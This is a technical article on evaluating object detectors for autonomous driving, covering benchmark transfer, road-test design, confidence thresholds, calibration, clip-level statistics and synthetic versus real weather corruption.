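A detector's rank on COCO barely predicts its rank on BDD100K. LLMDet-L ranks third on COCO but last on the combined score, behind an OWLv2 model that scores 17 points lower on COCO.

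COCO-O doesn't predict the road results reliably either. Training OWLv2 on LVIS, which consists of COCO photos with more detailed labels, lowered its COCO-O score from 42.4 to 23.9 but doubled its combined score on BDD100K's road images.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the scores are calculated. COCO's mAP doesn't depend on how high a detector's confidences are, while the BDD100K scores discard boxes with confidence below 0.5. A detector that ranks its boxes well but gives them low confidences would therefore score well on COCO and badly on BDD100K, and a lower threshold might recover some of the loss. A vehicle also needs only a short list of prompts, not thousands of phrases.

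A second test is closer to normal use. Carion and colleagues prompted the systems with the eight class names in BDD100K and measured how well each one detected, named and followed objects in the dataset's videos. SAM 3 scored 47.2. With LLMDet as the detector and the same tracker, the score fell to 28.9. This is the 18-point gap mentioned at the start of the section, between detectors that score 56.4 and 55.6 on COCO.

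### Were the road images in the training data?

SAM 3's results on BDD100K don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar roads, because some of its training images came from BDD100K. Even if the test images weren't among them, SAM 3 trained on the same kind of footage. The other detectors didn't train on SAM 3's training images, so its lead reflects both a better design and more relevant data.

SAM 3 also does well on Cityscapes, which isn't on its list of training sources. It scored 65.2 at labeling every pixel, compared with 44.2 for APE-D, which has the higher COCO score. So training on BDD100K probably doesn't explain all of SAM 3's lead, though this test doesn't measure how well it separates one pedestrian from another.

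The same doubt applies to COCO-O. SAM 3 loses only 0.7 points between COCO and COCO-O, which gives it an effective robustness of 30.3. The best detector in the 2023 comparison, EVA, had 28.9. Mao and colleagues warned at the time that detectors with very large training sets may have been trained on images like those in COCO-O. If a detector has trained on sketches and snow scenes, its high effective robustness doesn't show how it would handle something new. A team can avoid most of this doubt by testing on footage it records itself after the detector's release.

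### When both the words and the images are unfamiliar

A detector on the road may meet an unfamiliar object in poor conditions, such as an auto-rickshaw in haze. *ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar objects and changed conditions together. Its 46,949 images are altered LVIS photos, and their labels cover all 1,203 LVIS classes. The images fall into 15 groups, of which nine are artistic styles and the other six are rain, haze, changed lighting, low resolution, noise and blur.

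| Detector | Ordinary LVIS photos | Altered photos | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVtor (the paper's own method) | 37.1 | 23.6 | 64% |
| F-ViT | 36.0 | 22.2 | 62% |
| YOLOE | 35.2 | 10.3 | 29% |
| OWL-ViT | 34.6 | 21.5 | 62% |
| YOLO-World | 28.7 | 20.2 | 70% |

YOLOE leads YOLO-World by 6.5 points on ordinary photos but trails it by 9.9 on altered ones. Both were trained on the same datasets, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the reversal.

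Scores seem to drop slightly more on unfamiliar classes than on familiar ones. F-ViT kept 63 percent of its score on frequent classes and 58 percent on rare classes it had never trained on.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write more detailed prompts describing each object's shape and parts. These raised YOLO-World's score on the altered photos by 0.4 points and YOLOE's by 1.0, so better wording alone is unlikely to fix a detector that fails in bad conditions.

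The type of damage matters more. A smaller F-ViT scored 26.5 on clean images, 24.5 in light haze and 20.7 in thicker haze, but only 13.7 with mild noise. Noise is common in night footage, so the detector may also do worse on the road at night. But the test contains no real road footage, and its artistic styles strongly affect the overall scores.

### What fine-tuning recovers

The transfer losses calculated earlier suggest that road training could add about 17 points on BDD100K and 20 on Cityscapes to a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN. Some of the gain from road images is available without labels. *Beyond Boundaries* tested a Cityscapes-trained detector on BDD100K before and after it adapted to unlabelled BDD100K images, and compared it with a detector trained on BDD100K's labels:

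| Road user | Before adaptation | After adaptation, no new labels | Trained on BDD100K labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 57.0 | 72.3 | 87.9 |
| Person | 43.7 | 54.9 | 74.9 |
| Motorcycle | 17.7 | 32.9 | 68.3 |
| Bicycle | 15.6 | 29.0 | 53.8 |
| Mean of all seven classes | 28.3 | 43.0 | 66.2 |

These scores probably also use an IoU threshold of 0.50. Adaptation recovered 39 percent of the overall gap. It recovered half the gap for cars but only 30 percent for motorcycles, so labels seem most valuable for the road users that the original detector handles worst.

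For text-prompted detectors, a few labels help most with unfamiliar objects. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned SAM 3 on 13 small datasets, two of which have some connection to roads:

| Labelled examples per class | Vehicles | Potholes | Mean of 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 29.3 | 61.0 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 36.5 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 68.0 | 45.4 | 71.8 |
| All available | 72.1 | 58.6 | 75.8 |

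Fine-tuning on all the labels doubled the score for potholes but added only 7.1 points for vehicles, which SAM 3 already detected fairly well.

With enough labels, a large text-prompted model has little advantage over a small detector with a fixed class list. On the 100 datasets that Robinson and colleagues used, SAM 3 scored 15.2 without training, 36.5 with ten examples per class and 61.6 with all the labels. LW-DETR, a much smaller detector, scored 59.8 with all the labels. The largest RF-DETR beat a fine-tuned Grounding DINO by 1.2 points and ran 20 times as fast. A team planning to label thousands of road frames can therefore choose a detector mainly for its speed.

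Fine-tuning on one road dataset may not help much on another. *Robust Onion* (2026) fine-tuned GLIP-T on BDD100K, changing only the layers that combine images and text. Accuracy rose by about 33 percent on BDD100K, but by 9 percent on simulated KITTI scenes, 5 percent on Foggy Cityscapes and 2 percent on DAWN's bad-weather photos. The fine-tuned detector also did poorly on COCO, so its earlier COCO score no longer applied.

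## How should a labelled road test be designed?

A labelled road test should measure how many road users a detector finds, and how often it raises a false alarm, at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. The uncertainty in the result depends mainly on the number of separate clips, not the number of frames. In the example below, 30,000 labelled frames from 100 clips carry about as much information as 331 independent observations.

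A team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the intended conditions of use: the roads, countries, speeds, hours and weather, the camera and its position on the vehicle, the road users that matter, and the distance at which the vehicle needs to detect them.
2. Run the whole test program on COCO's validation photos and check that it reproduces the detector's published score.
3. Record drives across the intended conditions and pick clips from them at random.
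4. Divide the footage into a tuning set and a test set, with whole drives and places in one or the other.
5. Label both sets by the same written rules.
6. Choose the confidence threshold, input size and class mapping on the tuning set, then freeze them.
7. Run the detector on the test set once. Report each slice with its number of clips and objects and its margin of error.

Step 2 takes little time and can prevent a serious mistake, which is to blame the road footage for a low score caused by the code. Taylor and colleagues measured YOLOv8x at 53.2 mAP on COCO, close to the published 53.9. But the research code they were reproducing shifted the detector's boxes slightly in a conversion step and removed duplicates more strictly, and the resulting boxes scored 45.1. When the code processed images eight at a time, the shift grew and the score fell to 10.7.

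### Choosing the clips

A random number generator should pick the clips, because people looking for useful footage tend to pick busy streets, and a false alarm rate measured on busy streets doesn't apply to quiet ones. The test should also include empty roads, since every box a detector draws there is a false alarm.

A random sample would include very few rainy nights. The team can record extra ones, as long as it notes their true share of normal driving and corrects for the difference afterwards.

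Filming in new places probably adds more variety to a road test than returning to the same streets a week later. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, trained a classifier to tell two sets of recorded traffic situations apart. It was right 53.3 percent of the time when the sets came from different weeks in the same region, and 66.5 percent when they came from different regions in the same week. Guessing would give 50 percent. They didn't compare seasons, which may differ more than weeks do.

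### Keeping tuning and test footage apart

A pretrained detector hasn't trained on the team's footage, but the team can still fit its own choices, such as the confidence threshold, to that footage. Suppose the team has 100 clips of 300 frames each and picks a fifth of all frames at random for tuning, leaving the rest for testing. Every clip will almost certainly appear in both sets, and most test frames will have a nearly identical frame in the tuning set. A threshold that happens to suppress a false alarm in a shop window during tuning will suppress it in the test as well.

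The data should be split by drive and place, not just by clip, because a vehicle may pass the same shop every day and record it in many clips. Taylor and colleagues kept near-duplicate frames together whenever they divided their data. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) went further by training and tuning driving detectors on one dataset, nuImages, and testing them on 45,000 images from another, BDD100K. This is a harder and more realistic test of new surroundings, but it also introduces a second set of labelling rules.

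If the team changes the detector after seeing the test results and runs the test again, the test set becomes tuning data. A team that expects to compare several versions should hold back some drives for testing the final version.

### Writing the labelling rules

The labelling rules should state in advance whether boxes cover only the visible part of an object or all of it, how small an object can be before annotators skip it, and how to handle crowds. They should also cover odd cases such as mannequins and reflections, which are common on shopping streets. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) ask in *TIDE* whether either should count.

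Annotators should label each image from scratch rather than start from the boxes of the detector under test. If they start from those boxes, they will tend to accept them and overlook the same pedestrians the detector missed, which raises its measured recall.

Two people should label a small share of the clips independently, so that the team can score one person's boxes against the other's, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with two versions of COCO's labels. If two careful people agree on only 85 percent of distant pedestrians, a detector with 80 percent recall on them is close to the best the test can measure.

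### Why mAP can't set the threshold

Adding low-confidence boxes almost never lowers AP, because they go to the end of the ranking. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that AP was highest at a confidence threshold of zero for all five detectors they plotted. A vehicle that used this threshold would receive many false boxes.

They recommend a measure called localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which counts false boxes, missed objects and poorly placed boxes together:

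LRP = (FP + FN + sum of position errors) / (TP + FP + FN)

Each correct box has a position error of (1 − IoU) / (1 − the IoU threshold), which is 0 for a perfect box and 1 for a box that barely counts as a match. Lower LRP is better. For the image with four cars from the first section, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, the two measures give:

| Confidence threshold | Cars found | False boxes | AP | LRP |
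|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

AP is the same at thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50, even though the lower threshold adds a false box and detects no more cars. LRP penalises the extra box, but its best threshold here is 0.80, at which the detector misses half the cars. LRP gives a missed car and a false box equal weight, which few vehicle designers would agree with.

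The parts of LRP are easier to interpret than the total, and a developer can use them directly. For example, Co-DETR scores 64.5 mAP on COCO. At the thresholds Kuzucu and colleagues chose for it, it finds 77.3 percent of the objects, and 89.9 percent of its boxes are correct.

### Fixing the operating point

The simplest way to choose the threshold is to decide how many false alarms the vehicle can tolerate, then use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on the tuning footage. Setting each detector's threshold this way also makes comparisons fair. At a shared threshold of 0.5, a detector that gives lower confidence scores would look worse than an equally good one that gives higher scores.

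Alternatively, the team can set a limit on misses. Taylor and colleagues used conformal risk control, a method that adds a safety margin for small samples. It picks the highest threshold at which

n / (n + 1) × (mean miss rate) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of tuning images. With a limit of 20 percent, the mean miss rate in the tuning data must be no more than 18.4 percent if n is 50, and 19.8 percent if n is 500. The expected miss rate on new images then stays within the limit, provided that they come from the same conditions and that the images are interchangeable. Neighbouring video frames aren't, so a road test should use the miss rate of each clip and let n be the number of clips.

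Some limits on the miss rate can't be met at any confidence threshold. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the detector drew no matching box for 11 to 18 percent of the objects even at a threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could have brought misses down to 10 percent.

Taylor and colleagues also propose that a team decide how many false alarms, λ, it would accept to avoid one miss. The team should then keep every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1 / (1 + λ), which is 9.1 percent for λ = 10. Taylor and colleagues estimated this probability with a separate model fitted to BDD100K. In the fog images of DAWN, 17 percent of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1 percent were real objects, so the rule discarded some boxes it should have kept.

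Whichever method the team chooses, the tuning footage should come from the conditions in which the detector will be used. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained detector and measured an LRP of 60.3 when they fitted its confidence adjustments and thresholds to BDD100K, compared with 57.2 when they fitted them to Cityscapes images. Another road dataset is therefore an imperfect substitute for the team's own footage.

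A poor threshold often makes a detector miss objects. Taylor and colleagues quote a result from Oksuz and colleagues, whose version of Faster R-CNN used thresholds from nuImages. On BDD100K, it missed 58.1 percent of the objects, while only 13.2 percent of its boxes were wrong. The objects may also have been harder to detect, but a lower threshold would probably have balanced the two kinds of error better.

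### False alarms per hour and misses by distance

Precision doesn't show how often a vehicle would react to an object that isn't there. At 30 frames per second, one false box in every 100 frames adds up to 1,080 false boxes per hour. If each false object stays in view for 30 frames, those boxes make up 36 separate alarms. The team should count alarms, using a written rule for joining false boxes in neighbouring frames, because a vehicle would brake only once for a shadow detected in 30 consecutive frames.

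The team should break recall down by distance, since a single figure depends heavily on how many distant people the annotators labelled. If the vehicle has lidar, it can supply the distances. Otherwise, the team can estimate them from the height of each labelled box by reversing the earlier formula for height in pixels, but this requires guessing the person's real height. With the example camera, a box 34 pixels tall could be an adult at 50 metres or a 1.1-metre child at 32 metres. On flat roads, how far the feet appear below the horizon in the image gives a better estimate because it doesn't depend on the person's height.

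The team should also report detection delay, which the section on live video covers. To measure it, annotators need to label each road user from the first frame where it is visible.

### Slices and their counts

A road test should report the number of objects in each slice next to the score. In the night images that Mahin and colleagues used, each of the three YOLO detectors found five of the 22 trucks, a recall of 22.7 percent. Even if the trucks were independent, the true recall could plausibly be from 10 to 43 percent. Faster R-CNN's recall of 40.9 percent looks much better, but it found only four more trucks.

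The same images contain 829 people. YOLO11m found 36 percent of them, plus or minus about 3 points if the detections were independent. A table that gives the truck and person scores to four decimal places without the counts makes the two scores look equally reliable.

A team that checks many slices of the test data may find some that look different only by chance. Before running the test, the team should name the few slices it cares about most, such as pedestrians at night within 40 metres. It can treat surprising results in other slices as reasons to collect more clips.

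### Calibration under shift

A detector is well calibrated if its confidences match the share of its boxes that are right. This matters if the planner weighs a box by its confidence. Testers usually sort the boxes into confidence bands and calculate:

Calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of boxes in the band × |mean confidence − precision|)

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a confidence of 0.6. Of these, 800 come from daytime footage, where 70 percent are right, and 200 come from night footage, where 20 percent are right. In total, 600 are right, so the overall calibration error is zero, yet the detector is underconfident by day and badly overconfident at night. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across datasets, warns that such errors can also vary by class and object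 size. Calibration, like recall, should therefore be measured separately for each of these groups.

Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar images, but not always. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) tested two COCO-trained detectors, with their last layers retrained for ten traffic-related classes, on photos from COCO and Open Images. Calibration error, measured slightly differently in this paper, was higher on Open Images, rising from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for Faster R-CNN. It hardly changed on photos of giraffes and elephants. The animals in the Open Images photos were about 50 percent larger than those in COCO and easier to detect, so difficulty seems to matter more than the change of dataset. None of the photos came from a vehicle camera.

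A detector can have a low calibration error and still miss objects. Mahin and colleagues' three YOLO detectors had calibration errors below 0.03 in every condition, including at night, when their mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 fell by more than half. Calibration error covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a missed pedestrian doesn't raise it. A large number of boxes with correctly low confidence can also keep the average error low. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore measure calibration only on boxes with confidence above the operating threshold.

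With labelled tuning footage, a team can correct the confidences without retraining the detector. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve from the detector's confidence to the share of boxes that are right. Kuzucu and colleagues tried it on a COCO-trained detector:

| Images used to fit the correction | Calibration error on COCO |
|---|---|
| None (original confidences) | 12.8 |
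| Objects365 | 14.2 |
| COCO | 1.3 |

Errors are on a scale of 100. The correction greatly reduced them when the fitting and test images came from the same collection, but slightly increased them when the images came from different collections. A curve fitted to COCO photos could fail on road footage in the same way.

Recalibration also can't restore lost detections. For a Cityscapes-trained detector in simulated fog, it lowered a related calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but LRP stayed at about 69, compared with 57 on clear images.

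### Breaking down the errors with TIDE

TIDE is a free program that sorts a detector's mistakes into six types. For each type, it corrects those mistakes alone, recalculates AP and reports the gain. These are the gains for Mask R-CNN on COCO, where its AP is 61.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.50:

| Type of error | Definition | Gain in AP if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | 3.3 |
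| Poor box | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Wrong class and poor box | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | A second box on an object already matched | 0.2 |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | 4.1 |
| Missed object | No box with a wrong class or poor position accounts for the miss | 7.0 |

The gains add up to 22.0 points, although the score is 38.3 points short of 100. Correcting two error types together usually raises the score more than the sum of correcting each alone, so the gains show which problems are largest but not how much of the shortfall each one accounts for.

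Bolya and colleagues also explain why the program corrects each error type separately. An older COCO tool corrected the types one after another, which made those corrected later look more important. Moving background errors earlier in the sequence made them look much less important, although the detector's output was the same.

The IoU threshold matters even more. At 0.90, Mask R-CNN's AP is 12.0. Correcting box positions would add 55.1 points, while correcting missed objects would add 4.9. A team that mainly cares about missed pedestrians should therefore run TIDE at 0.50.

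The test should also remove boxes below the operating threshold before running TIDE. TIDE normally uses every box, however low its confidence, so it doesn't count a pedestrian as missed if the correct box has a confidence of only 0.02, even though a vehicle would ignore that box.

On Cityscapes, Bolya and colleagues found that missed objects were a major problem and background errors were almost absent. They attributed this to the dataset's many small objects and dense labels. On COCO, bad labels accounted for 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and 30 of its 100 most confident position errors. The review of confident false positives described in the section on labels should therefore come before TIDE.

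TIDE sorts errors by type but doesn't identify their causes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of how detectors miss objects, found that TIDE's "poor box" errors mostly come from the part of the detector that names objects, not the part that positions boxes. A high figure for poor boxes therefore doesn't prove that training the detector to position boxes better would help.

### What 30,000 frames are worth

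If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Each extra frame from the same clip therefore adds less information than a frame from a new clip. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of observations per clip, and r is the correlation between two observations from the same clip. If r is 0, misses are scattered at random across clips, and if r is 1, the detector finds the target in every frame of a clip or in none. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

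Take 100 clips of 300 frames, with one target object per frame and a correlation of 0.3:

Design effect = 1 + (299 × 0.3) = 90.7

Effective sample size = 30,000 / 90.7 = 331

If the detector's recall is 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 331) = 0.043

or about 4 points either way. Treating all 30,000 frames as independent would give a margin of about 0.5 points. Two detectors with recalls of 80 and 82 percent would then seem clearly different when they may not be.

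The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. At an average recall of 80 percent, it means that recall in individual clips has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A team can run a small pilot test to check how much recall varies across its own clips.

The formula also shows how to spend a labelling budget. The table keeps recall at 80 percent and the correlation at 0.3:

| Clips | Labelled frames per clip | Total frames | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
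|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 331 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 309 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 811 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,875 | 1.8 points |

Labelling every tenth frame of the original clips costs a tenth as much and widens the margin by only 0.2 points. Spreading the same 3,000 labels over 1,000 clips cuts the margin by more than half. Sparse labels are enough to measure recall but not delay or flicker, so the team may want to label a smaller set of clips in full.

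The same mistake is common in tests of language models, which often include several versions of one question. *evalci* (2026), a program for analysing such tests, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. In the road example, the correct margin is about 9.5 times the naive one, because each clip contributes 300 frames.

### Resampling whole clips

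The design effect formula works best for planning. Real clips differ in length and in the number of road users, and the formula for the margin doesn't apply to AP. After the test, a team can get a margin for any score by resampling:

1. Draw 100 clips at random from the 100 test clips, putting each one back after drawing it. Some clips will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on all the frames of the drawn clips.
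3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is the 95 percent interval.

Suppose a test has five clips, each with 100 labelled pedestrians, and the detector's recall is 95, 90, 90, 85 and 40 percent. The average is 80 percent. A draw that leaves out the last clip might give 95, 95, 90, 85 and 85, an average of 90. A draw that includes it twice might give 95, 90, 85, 40 and 40, an average of 70. The wide range correctly reflects how much the result depends on one bad clip. Drawing individual frames would hide this, because nearly every draw would contain about the same share of frames from that clip.

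*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls resampling whole groups "the standard remedy for clustered data". If several clips come from one drive, the drive is the group to resample. With only a handful of clips or drives, the confidence interval tends to be too narrow, because so few can't represent all the streets the team didn't visit.

To compare two detectors, the team should score both on the same clips in each draw and record the difference. This largely cancels out the variation caused by some clips being hard for every detector. A 3-point difference in recall can be clearly significant, even when each recall has a margin of error of 4 points, if one detector is slightly better in nearly every clip.

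### When the test finds no failures

Resampling fails if the detector made no mistakes, since every draw then has a score of 100 percent and the interval has no width. In that case, the team can use the rule of three. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance:

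(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 100 independent clips, it could still fail in up to 3 percent of such encounters. Counting the 30,000 frames as separate encounters would give a limit of 0.01 percent, 300 times too low. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 separate encounters without a failure.

The rule also applies to driving time. If the detector raises no false alarms in 10 hours of driving, and false alarms occur independently, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per hour. A vehicle in daily use could still have a false alarm every few hours.

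### Correcting for a different mix of conditions

A test rarely has the same mix of conditions as everyday use. If the team knows the recall in each condition, it can calculate the overall recall for any mix:

Overall recall = sum of (share of objects in a condition × recall in that condition)

Suppose recall is 85 percent by day and 60 percent at night. If 10 percent of the road users appear at night, overall recall is (0.9 × 85) + (0.1 × 60) = 82.5 percent. If 40 percent appear at night, it is (0.6 × 85) + (0.4 × 60) = 75 percent. The same detector could therefore have 7.5 points lower recall for a delivery company that works evenings than for a school bus operator.

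Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of clips. If 90 of the 100 clips from before were recorded by day and 10 at night, the margin is about 4 points for the mix with 10 percent night objects. It rises to about 7 points for the mix with 40 percent, because the result then depends heavily on the 10 night clips. With 50 clips of each kind, the margin for the 40 percent mix falls to about 4.4 points, which is why it helps to record more night footage than its normal share.

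The team should weight recall by shares of road users and false alarms per hour by shares of driving time. For precision, the team should instead reweight the counts of correct and false boxes, then divide the reweighted correct count by the sum of the two.

AP can't be averaged across conditions in this way, because it depends on how boxes from all conditions rank against one another. Suppose two pedestrians appear by day and two at night:

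| Footage | Boxes in order of confidence | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 correct, 0.8 correct, 0.7 false | 1.00 |
| Night | 0.6 correct, 0.5 correct | 1.00 |
| Both together | 0.9 correct, 0.8 correct, 0.7 false, 0.6 correct, 0.5 correct | 0.90 |

In the daytime ranking, the false box comes after both pedestrians, so it doesn't lower AP. In the combined ranking, it comes before the two night pedestrians and lowers the precision at those detections. The combined AP is therefore 0.90, which no weighted average of the day and night APs can produce, because both are 1.00. To estimate AP for a different mix, the team must weight the individual boxes and objects and recalculate the precision-recall curve.

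### Road tests whose routes have changed

Two rounds of road tests can differ in ways nobody has identified, as well as in easily labelled conditions such as day and night. Lu and colleagues developed a method that finds these unidentified differences and corrects for them. It evaluates the driving of a whole vehicle rather than the performance of a detector, using the share of recorded situations in which the ride became uncomfortable.

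A neural network condenses each situation into 64 numbers, based on the road layout and the positions, speeds and types of nearby road users. A classifier then uses these numbers to distinguish the old round from the new one. If it can't, no correction is necessary. If it can do so very easily, the rounds are too different for the method to identify particular causes. Between these extremes, the program searches for groups of similar situations that are more common in one round. For example, if U-turns make up 2 percent of the old round and 6 percent of the new one, each old U-turn counts three times.

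On test routes from different weeks, the method found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road. Lu and colleagues used one week's results to predict the discomfort rate in two other weeks. After the correction, the predictions differed from the true values by 0.96 and 0.50 percent. The weeks were already fairly similar, so this doesn't show that the method would work between cities.

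The correction relies on two assumptions. First, every kind of situation in the new round must also occur in the old one, because weighting can't make up for missing data. Second, situations that the network represents similarly must have the same average outcome in both rounds.

The second assumption would probably fail for a detector test. The network receives no information about light, rain or image quality, so its inputs can be identical for a pedestrian crossing at noon and one crossing at midnight. Those inputs also come from the vehicle's own logs, which may omit pedestrians the vehicle failed to detect. A version for detectors would need to compare the images themselves and identify road users from human labels.

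## What can be learned without labelling new footage?

Without labelling new footage, a team can find out which kinds of image damage a detector handles badly and often tell which of several detectors is best, but it can't reliably find out how many road users a detector misses. One method for estimating mAP without labels was wrong by 6.3 points on a pedestrian dataset where the true score was 11.8.

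The cheapest tests reuse labels that already exist. If a program darkens or blurs a labelled image, the boxes stay where they were.

### Fifteen kinds of artificial damage

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built COCO-C and Cityscapes-C in this way from the validation images of the two datasets. Their program damages each image in 15 ways, at five strengths each. The damage includes noise, several kinds of blur, JPEG compression, and artificial snow, frost and fog. They average the detector's mAP over all 75 versions and compare it with the score on the clean images:

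Share kept = mean mAP on damaged images / mAP on clean images

These are some of the results for COCO-trained detectors:

| Detector | Backbone | COCO | COCO-C | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| HTC | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |

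Faster R-CNN loses about 18 points with either backbone, so the larger backbone keeps a bigger share of its score mainly because it starts higher. Cascade R-CNN improves the part of the detector that draws the boxes, but most of that gain disappears on damaged images. This agrees with the COCO-O results, where the backbone also mattered most.

The score of a Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes fell by about two-thirds on Cityscapes-C, from 36.4 to 12.2. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as an explanation.

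Neither test measures how well a detector transfers from photos to road footage, because COCO-C still consists of photographers' pictures and the detector in the Cityscapes-C test had been trained on Cityscapes. To study the effects of transfer and image corruption together, a team can run the same free program on a labelled road dataset and test its COCO-trained detector on the corrupted images.

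The amount an image changes is a poor predictor of how much a detector's accuracy drops. Impulse noise, which gives wrong values to a few scattered pixels, lowers accuracy far more than artificial fog, which alters nearly every pixel but leaves outlines in place.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on real BDD100K images. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather images kept 99 percent of its score in rain and 85 percent in snow. One trained on daytime images kept 72 percent at night. These losses are much smaller than those on COCO-C, but many of BDD100K's "rainy" images show only a wet road.

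They then tried to make the detector more robust by adding a copy of every training image repainted in the style of a random painting. Comparing the gains shows how well artificial tests predict an improvement on real images:

| Test | Clean score | Damaged score, normal training | Damaged score, with repainted copies | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
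| Thick artificial fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

Training on the repainted copies helped in every case, which supports Michaelis and colleagues' view that robustness to artificial damage is connected to robustness to real damage. But it recovered a larger share of the loss on artificial damage than on real snow or darkness, so its result in artificial fog would overstate how much it helps at night.

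Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of damage across many models. The models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and all had trained on Cityscapes. Each was scored on Cityscapes-C images of medium strength and on ACDC, the real bad-weather dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly, up to a fixed scale:

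| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 percent of the variation in the models' scores in real fog (the correlation is 0.35, which is then squared). Artificial frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, does better. The brightness test makes images lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to predict performance in the dark.

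Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over all kinds of damage is a reliable stand-in when comparing models. This may overstate its reliability, because a stronger model usually scores higher on any test. Some of the 0.76 probably reflects that general quality, which effective robustness is meant to correct for. A high correlation also doesn't mean the losses are the same size.

### Why artificial fog can be too hard

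The fog in COCO-C covers near and distant objects alike. Foggy Cityscapes is more realistic because it uses the distance to each point in the scene:

Colour in fog = e^(−βd) × true colour + (1 − e^(−βd)) × colour of the fog

Here d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. In the thickest fog (β = 0.02), 82 percent of an object's own colour gets through at 10 metres, 37 percent at 50 metres and 14 percent at 100 metres. Michaelis and colleagues' Cityscapes-trained detector kept 83 percent of its score in the thinnest fog (β = 0.005) and 51 percent in the thickest.

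Real fog seems to harm detection less. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) fine-tuned a large detector, EVA-02, and reports unexpectedly high scores in ACDC's fog. In the tests described earlier, Grounding DINO also scored higher in ACDC's fog than in its snow, rain or darkness.

The labels may explain part of the difference. Foggy Cityscapes keeps the boxes that people drew on the clear images, including those around distant pedestrians almost hidden by the added fog, and the detector loses points for missing them. In real fog, an annotator may not see such pedestrians either, and so may leave them unlabelled. A low score in artificial fog can therefore better reflect the danger of missing pedestrians, even if it poorly predicts the score on a real foggy dataset.

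Real test sets are too small to settle the question. Taylor and colleagues note that Foggy Driving, a set of real photos, has 101 images. Comparisons across datasets are also affected by differences other than weather. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) added artificial fog and rain to KITTI but took real rain from nuScenes and Waymo, so the cameras and streets also differed.

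A team can at least check that its artificial weather is realistically strong. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measured two properties of real rainy photos and two of real snowy ones. It kept an artificial version only if that version's measurements fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photos. The paper warns that this checks appearance and doesn't show that a ranking of models would hold in real weather.

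### Simulators and generated images

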